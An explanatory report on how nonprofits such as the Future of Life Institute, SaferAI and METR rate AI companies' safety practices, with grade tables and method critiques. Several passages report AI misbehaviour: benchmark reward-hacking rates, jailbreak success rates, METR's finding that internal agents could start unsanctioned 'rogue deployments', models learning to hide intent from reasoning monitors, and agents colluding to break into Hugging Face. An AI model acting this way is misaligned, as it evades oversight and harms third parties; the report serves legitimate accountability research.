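# How nonprofits assess AI companies on safety: methods, credibility and limits

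## What are nonprofit safety assessments of AI companies, and who carries them out?

Several nonprofits investigate how the companies that build the most capable AI systems manage the risks of those systems, and publish their conclusions as grades, percentage ratings or written reports. The companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese and European developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The assessors worry most about large-scale harm from AI help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. The practice is recent, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued its first index of AI companies in December 2024. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, published its first report based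 on confidential access to several companies in May 2026.

### Assessments, tests, inspections and audits

A safety assessment is a structured outside judgement of how a company manages the risks of its AI systems. Assessors ask, for example, whether the company checks for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, who has the authority to stop a release, and what happens to an employee who reports a problem.

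A model evaluation is narrower, because it tests one AI system. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer can use these figures to choose a model, but they don't show whether the developer knew about the behaviour before release or who approved the release. Assessors also use test results as evidence about a company, and METR both evaluates models and assesses companies.

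Unlike government inspectors, nonprofits cannot demand a company's records under threat of legal penalty, though recent laws have changed what companies must write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these laws. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give their risk-management policy to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Nonprofits can publicise a company's failure to follow its policy, but only the state can impose the fine.

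In a paid audit, the company hires the auditor and agrees the scope of the work. METR comes closest to this, since it works with companies under agreements. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model).

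Companies are also starting to promise to arrange outside assessments themselves. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories should have an external party assess their safety practices and should name a board committee to receive the findings. The four commitments the Center lists do not include publishing the findings, whereas a nonprofit assessment is meant largely to inform people outside the company.

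### System cards and safety frameworks

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of company document, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a company publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, which tests the company ran and which safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that covers future models too. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

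The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. Stelling and colleagues judge frameworks against an ideal version, in which the company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable standard of protection, such as how well its security withstands attempts to steal the model. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must meet the matching standard of protection or pause development or deployment until it can. Real frameworks are looser. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as a pause.

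Safety frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies pledged to write them. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that had kept the pledge and six that had not, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the pledge nor published a framework.

Anyone outside a company can compare the promises in its framework with its system card, where the company reports what it did with one model. This is one of the few checks available to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. One obvious weakness of the check is that the company writes both documents. If a system card doesn't mention a certain test, the company may have skipped the test or run it without publishing the result.

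### Four kinds of assessment

The broadest kind of assessment is the multi-domain index, which grades many aspects of a company's conduct so that companies can be compared. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index groups related indicators, such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, into six domains and gives each company one grade per domain. The domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff compile grading sheets with evidence on each company and answers from a written company survey. A panel of outside experts uses this material to set the grades.

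The Institute has published four editions: the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a summer *AI Safety Index* (2025), a winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) and a summer *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first in all of them. The scores follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence up to | Companies that answered the survey | Top score |
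|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 27 November 2024 | 2 | Anthropic, C (2.13) |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 24 June 2025 | 3 | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 8 November 2025 | 5 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 3 June 2026 | 5 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) |

Anthropic's half-point rise between the first two editions is hard to interpret because the Institute rebuilt the index in between. It cut the indicators from 42 to 33, dropping items such as carbon offsets, and shortened the survey from 85 questions to 34. Later editions are easier to compare. The summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the previous winter and added two, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of their systems. Military use had also been an indicator in 2024, but not in either 2025 edition. The review panel has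 also changed, though four people have served on it for every edition: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur.

A second kind of assessment rates a single document. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies almost entirely on their published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They deliberately excluded system cards because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting every document could favour the larger ones, and because a system card may record something that a company did once and then stopped doing. The narrower scope allows SaferAI to give a quotation and a reason for every score. However, the percentages measure what companies have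 committed to on paper, so a company with careful practices but a thin policy will score badly. The scores also predate some revisions to the frameworks, including the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI most recently updated its ratings in July 2026.

A dossier on one company records its conduct without grading it. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two nonprofit watchdogs, published The OpenAI Files in June 2025, when OpenAI was trying to change its corporate structure. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) reports that the dossier draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The two groups argued that the restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal duty to the public, and they called for stronger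 oversight. Much of the material had already appeared in the press, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in Fortune in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, so the dossier was useful mainly for collecting it in one place. It gives far more detail on leadership and culture than an index can, but readers can't use it to compare OpenAI with its competitors, because nobody applied the same effort to them.

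In an access-based review, the company agrees to give the assessor access to internal models, staff time or unpublished information about its models or practices. METR's Frontier Risk Report is the main example. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to information about how these companies use them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation.

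METR does not rank companies in these findings, which concern the industry's internal agents in general. It argues that assessing companies at regular intervals suits this kind of risk better than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it is released publicly. A company may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and an agent could misbehave inside the company during that period.

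These organisations borrow from one another. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute included SaferAI's analysis of safety frameworks in its own index. By summer 2026 it was using SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain, but its own panel did the scoring. When the Institute and SaferAI agree about a framework, they are therefore relying partly on the same evidence. The Institute also uses a list of technical safety research from AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and draws on a whistleblower support group for its work on whistleblowing policies.

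### No power to compel

All four kinds of assessor depend on what companies publish, volunteer or grant under agreement, and on what insiders leak. None can force a company to answer. For the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the questions; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material that was already public; and OpenAI declined to take part. The Institute could apply pressure only through its grades, and it took one step off the transparency grade of companies that did not engage.

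Participation has risen since then, but companies choose each time whether to respond. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first responded in winter 2025, and Meta in summer 2026. xAI, which had responded to every earlier survey, did not respond in summer 2026, nor did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Only Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has responded to all four surveys.

The five companies that answered the Institute's survey in summer 2026 ranked above the four that did not. But only a hundredth of a point separated fifth place from sixth, and a year earlier Anthropic had come first without answering, while Zhipu AI had answered and failed. Still, answering helps fill gaps in the evidence, and the Institute also counts engagement with the survey as an indicator. The pattern could mean that more careful companies are more willing to answer, that not answering lowers a company's score, or both.

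The lack of legal power also affects which questions an assessor asks. The Future of Life Institute picks indicators for which it can find evidence that distinguishes companies, so it leaves out some practices it considers critical. It cannot assess how much companies spend protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), because companies rarely disclose this. For the practices it does assess, it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

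Sources of evidence differ in how much cooperation they need from the company. Lawsuits, press investigations, leaks and testimony from former staff need none, and the company may resent them. System cards and safety frameworks need a company that is willing to publish, though it writes them for a general audience and chooses what to include. Survey answers and conversations with staff need more cooperation, because someone at the company has to answer an outsider's questions. Confidential access needs the most. It can bring the assessor closest to what happens inside the company, but the company decides whether to grant access and may ask the assessor to redact information before publication.

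Among these cases, a METR researcher had the most access, spending weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Shortly before the White House Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily committed to embedding external evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety.

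## What can investigators learn without the company's cooperation?

Without a company's cooperation, an investigator can learn what the company has promised, which tests it reports and how its products behave, but much less about what its staff do day to day. Companies publish system cards, safety frameworks and research papers. Journalists and courts reveal some of what companies would rather keep private, and anyone with access to a released model can test it.

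### Desk research for the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the summer 2026 edition of its index up to 3 June, using the same search procedure and standards of evidence for all nine companies. Its staff read system cards, research papers, policy documents and blog posts, and interviews and testimony by company leaders. They preferred a company's own documents to secondary reporting, and used news reports for practices that companies had not disclosed. They also included answers to the company survey, marked as such.

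A fixed cut-off date makes the comparison fairer, but evidence in this field goes out of date quickly. In its introduction, the Institute cites an interview published on 10 June in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the US military had used the company's system in connection with a deadly strike. Military use was one of the indicators, but the evidence given to reviewers stopped a week before the interview was published.

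The staff sort the evidence into one grading sheet per domain. For each indicator, they define what they are looking for, explain why it matters, list relevant laws and set out the facts for each company. They also summarise Chinese regulation for the reviewers. In the Institute's view, American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies may pay more attention to draft laws and government standards. If a Chinese company has published few promises, that may partly reflect what its government expects.

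One indicator in the risk assessment domain, "Dangerous Capability Evaluations", covers whether a company systematically tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The table summarizes the Institute's evidence on biological and chemical risk for two companies.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
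|---|---|---|
| Company's conclusion | "High" capability, below "Critical" | No risk level given |
| Reason | Below preset thresholds on the laboratory and design tests most relevant to "Critical"; above baselines on some knowledge tests | Results broadly similar to those of Grok 4 and other models |
| Tests | Include 350 virology troubleshooting questions and 108 protocol questions with a baseline from 19 PhD-level experts | General knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning and dual-use chemistry |
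| Outside testers listed | SecureBio and the US government's CAISI | None |
| Same version tested and released? | Yes | Not stated |
| Length of source passage | 8 pages | 2 pages |

The sheet contains no score, because the review panel does the grading. Two reviewers considered OpenAI's risk coverage the broadest of any company's. Another found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of data on whether the model could automate AI research. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the staff could only write "Not Mentioned" under biological and chemical risk.

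These entries summarize what the companies wrote, and nobody at the Institute reran the tests. An investigator also has to notice which model each piece of evidence is about. For example, the entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro draws partly on a report about its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, including early results from a laboratory trial of human uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. The Institute nevertheless concluded that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model it was assessing.

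### From a framework's wording to a percentage

SaferAI's method leaves less to the individual reviewer. Stelling and colleagues group their 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them with safeguards, and how it governs the process. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two more then checked every score for consistency between companies.

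Meta's score for risk modelling shows how the researchers turn text into a number. Risk modelling means working out how a model could lead to a particular harm. Meta writes in its framework that it develops threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome and maps "the potential causal pathways that could produce" it. It also publishes the scenarios, including one that describes the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, for example to demand a ransom, and lists capabilities that would enable it.

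That earned Meta 41%, the highest score of the twelve companies. Since 41% is not one of the seven permitted scores, it must combine narrower scores. Some of these were very low across the industry. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, and none scored above 10% for improving its risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

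The full results are below.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
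| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

The low scores led to harsh headlines, such as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), about the edition SaferAI released that July. But the researchers chose a demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The ceiling was 54%, three times the median score of 18%. It is probably the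 more useful comparison, because each of those provisions already exists at some company. The ceiling was highest for governance, at 75%. For example, only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was 0%. Other companies could presumably appoint one without waiting for new research.

The table describes earlier frameworks than those now in force. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel graded companies' safety frameworks based on SaferAI's indicators. It gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Google DeepMind is now ahead of Meta. It had updated its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but different people also did the grading, so the change of order may not mean much.

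Researchers can learn more by comparing versions of the same framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The Institute's reviewers found a similar weakening at Anthropic, which had promised to pause on its own if necessary and now promises to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. An outsider can date such changes precisely but often has to guess at the reasons, since companies don't always publish a log that justifies each change.

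### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, watermarks for AI-generated images and the security of model weights. (These are separate from the White House Accord of September 2026.) In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept the eight commitments.

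The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and searched for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had less time than the others.

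Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence on model-weight security. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure is possible, because if the other five companies each scored two-thirds, the average across all sixteen would be about 21%. The commitment to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities had the next lowest score, 34.4%. This is odd, because a company that pays rewards for such reports has good reason to advertise the rewards. On individual indicators, the researchers found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that shared non-public information with the government, and none that supported initiatives to help citizens understand AI.

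Watermarking had the highest average score, 92.2%, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a company could score zero on a commitment it had kept. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about what they did. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own disclosures and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because every company can raise its score by publishing more, but it also means that companies supply all the evidence used to judge them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the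 detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this, but their rule was to give credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal.

### Do the test results support the conclusion?

The methods described so far mostly establish whether a company has published something. Investigators can also check whether the company's reasoning holds up. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, did this on a separate site, AISafetyClaims.org, which he last updated in September 2025. The work is slow because it requires reading each system card closely. The investigator finds the company's claim about a dangerous capability, looks for the result that would have disproved it, and compares that with the result the company obtained. The investigator also has to judge whether the test was hard enough, because a model can look harmless if the testers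 gave it poor tools or too little time.

The Institute's grading sheets show that some claims are much easier to check than others. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 was below its "Critical" level for biological risk because the model fell short of thresholds the company had set in advance. If OpenAI publishes both the thresholds and the results, readers can compare them and then debate whether the thresholds are sensible.

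Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its measurements showed no sustained doubling in the pace at which its models were improving, and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework, based the second judgement on conversations with employees and observations of their work. These may well be better evidence than a benchmark, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

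When Meta tested its model Muse Spark for biological and chemical risks, it ran the sensitive tests without external tools and treated the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, and Meta did conclude that Muse Spark would meet its "high risk" threshold without safeguards. The same tests would have been weak support for a conclusion that the model was harmless, because testers who tried harder might have found more capability. Meta also claims that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", which needs separate evidence about the safeguards.

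xAI did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level, so there is no conclusion to check. Even among the leaders the check often fails for lack of a clear standard, since the Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely state their thresholds as numbers. An investigator can then say that the company has not shown its model to be safe, but cannot say that the model is unsafe.

### Court filings, journalism and leaks

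Everything above depends on documents that companies chose to publish. The OpenAI Files dossier is the clearest example of an assessment that draws on other sources, such as press investigations and the testimony of former employees. A company has little control over these sources, and they cover some subjects that hardly appear in system cards, such as how leaders treat staff who disagree with them.

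The sources vary widely in strength. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine, a ChatGPT user who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. They also considered a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. The jury heard both sides before reaching its finding, whereas a complaint gives one side's account, though it may quote internal documents that outsiders would not otherwise see. Testimony from former employees falls somewhere in between. They know the company from inside, but some left after a dispute, and most can describe only the period when they worked there. Several news articles may also trace back to a single source, so a long list of references can overstate how much independent support a claim has.

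This kind of evidence is also uneven, because a company that attracts many reporters and lawsuits will have more of it on record than one that doesn't, whatever their conduct. When the Institute's reviewers graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Both observations are correct, but neither shows whether an employee with a safety concern would be protected.

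### Testing released models

Outside testers can observe a model's behaviour directly, without relying on anyone's account of it. Gray Swan's researchers, for example, write their own benchmarks, test new releases on them and publish the results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which now covers 78 models. They keep the test items private so that developers don't train on them, intentionally or by accident. iAfrica reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

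To test safeguards, Gray Swan attacks a model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals) and measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, fifty of them at 2.9% would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. In practice they are not independent, and a company may notice and block the user.

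FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, addresses this problem by estimating the attacker's costs. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is easier to relate to a real threat than a success rate, since a state can afford more than an amateur.

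Test results apply to a particular model, so drawing conclusions about the company from them takes some care. In Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, an agent works through 25 ordinary scenarios and the testers record how often it cheats. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although Google DeepMind released them less than a week apart. The choice of model can therefore considerably change the impression of the company.

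Still, outside tests are valuable when a company publishes little. The Future of Life Institute includes results from four outside benchmark projects in its "Current Harms" domain, where its reviewers found Alibaba Cloud stronger than expected. The company got a C- in that domain but an F for risk assessment, where the Institute depends on what companies report about their own testing. However, the Institute treats good benchmark results as a minimum because the benchmarks don't cover harms such as self-harm by users or the effects of AI on education.

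Testers without special access also work with the public version of a model. Several companies internally test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a public model refuses to discuss a virus, an outsider learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not how much the model could reveal without it. Outsiders can start testing only after a model is released, when the release may already be causing harm.

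### What stays out of reach

The security of model weights is the clearest gap in what outsiders can learn. Companies have some good reasons to stay silent, because a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of their three indicators, so the others could probably say more without much risk. The Future of Life Institute instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This doesn't show how secure the weights are, since a company could test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still protect the weights poorly.

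Outsiders also can't establish whether staff follow a written policy. Sometimes a breach is visible, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, but most of the promises in a framework concern internal steps, such as who reviews a test result and whether that person can delay a launch. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well by writing detailed commitments and then ignore them. They say outsiders can't tell such a company from a careful one without independent auditing. Outsiders can't assess the quality of a commitment either, because a company may set a threshold that satisfies the criterion but is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

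Models that companies use internally are mostly hidden as well. The Institute's indicator on dangerous capability tests covers only released models, because companies disclose too little about the others. Outside testers can't examine an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. To learn about these subjects, investigators usually need the company to give them unpublished information or access to its internal models.

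## What changes when a company opens confidential material?

An assessor with confidential access can catch mistakes that nobody could find from public material. But readers usually can't see the evidence, so they have to trust the assessor's account of it.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR checked the argument before publication, in its first review of an Anthropic risk report. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such thoughts out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring it.

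According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have prompted this correction, because Anthropic gave its first answer in private. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, so readers can't check the other answers Anthropic gave.

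### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a larger exercise, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked its own question, whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, instead of checking a company's argument. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May.

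METR, advised by the law firm Neal & Leroy, first negotiated agreements with the companies. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. According to METR, this included some information about how the models were built and private reports of incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

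METR could test some of this itself, drawing on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, so it did not have to rely on the companies' own test results. For other evidence, it had only the companies' statements. For example, the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and METR counted this as a reason to think that monitoring the reasoning would work. Anthropic's corrected checklist answer shows that a company can be mistaken about this even when it is trying to help.

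METR sorted the evidence under three headings: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

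Companies could keep facts about themselves out of the public report, but they had no right to approve the report or veto METR's conclusions about the industry. This was an improvement for METR, which had previously had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval.

### What METR conceded

METR lists the weaknesses of the process in its report and says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It generally attributes this to its dependence on good relationships with companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, and the terms of the pilot fit that description.

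Probably the most important concession was that a company could withdraw for any reason before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not mention it. METR says it offered this option for the sake of its relationships, and a company with no earlier report of this kind to judge by would understandably want it. But because companies approved disclosures only after METR had prepared the private reports, a company could have read METR's assessment of it and then left. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn, and the companies that stay in such an exercise may be the ones with the least to hide.

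Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. They have legitimate reasons to do so, since details of how they train models would help competitors. But METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the text doesn't note these removals. METR also states that it knows of no other redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Readers can take this as METR's assurance that the conclusions stand, but they can't see how much supporting evidence is missing or check METR's judgement of what was important.

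METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It presented this as notice, not as a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was a small concession and probably improved the report, because the companies knew facts that METR could have got wrong. But readers don't see the draft, so they can't tell which sentences changed after a company commented.

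METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. Any careful author drops weak claims, but METR lists this among the ways its relationships with companies affected its work. That suggests it might have included some of these claims in a report on companies it didn't need to work with again. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR had no suspicions about a company or had suspicions it couldn't prove.

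Finally, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It gives no separate reason for this, but a company that expected to look worst would have had a strong reason not to take part. This hardly affects a government official who wants to know about risk across the industry, but it deprives an employee or customer choosing between the four companies of a great deal of information. METR knew more about the companies' internal practices than the reviewers of any public index, and it reports that their monitoring systems varied in quality but doesn't rank them.

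### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

When METR reviews a risk report by Anthropic, the company has already chosen the question and written the argument. METR then decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, a critique by its internal stress-testing team and sample data from its tests.

METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's checklist answers with what its staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is very little evidence. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone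 into the newer model. When it announced the review, METR said it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its methods would not withstand a company trying to game them.

The review dealt with redactions better than the Frontier Risk Report did. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had removed and why, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between its interests and the public's, and whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. It identified the only ones that were material to its assessment, which concerned differences between Anthropic's models. Readers still can't see the missing text, but they know where it was and roughly what it covered. In exchange for access, METR accepted a non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic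 reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received an updated version of the report partway through, so it published separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and the one it received on 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differ. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded. For the October review, METR had published only the final text and the number of issues it had raised in an earlier version (6 significant and 17 minor, compared with 3 and 9 at the end).

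METR's harshest assessment came in May and concerned Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had cited a survey on how its models were used, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

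This verdict is evidence against the suspicion that an assessor with confidential access will simply endorse what the company says. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also drew on material from its March review, including five passages missing from the public version of the earlier report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can follow METR's criticism of the survey, but they cannot see this other material.

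### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

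OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. This left out unsanctioned communication between agents during training, which had begun in May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI gave reasons for both dates, and said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access to its systems then, and the transcripts supported this. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

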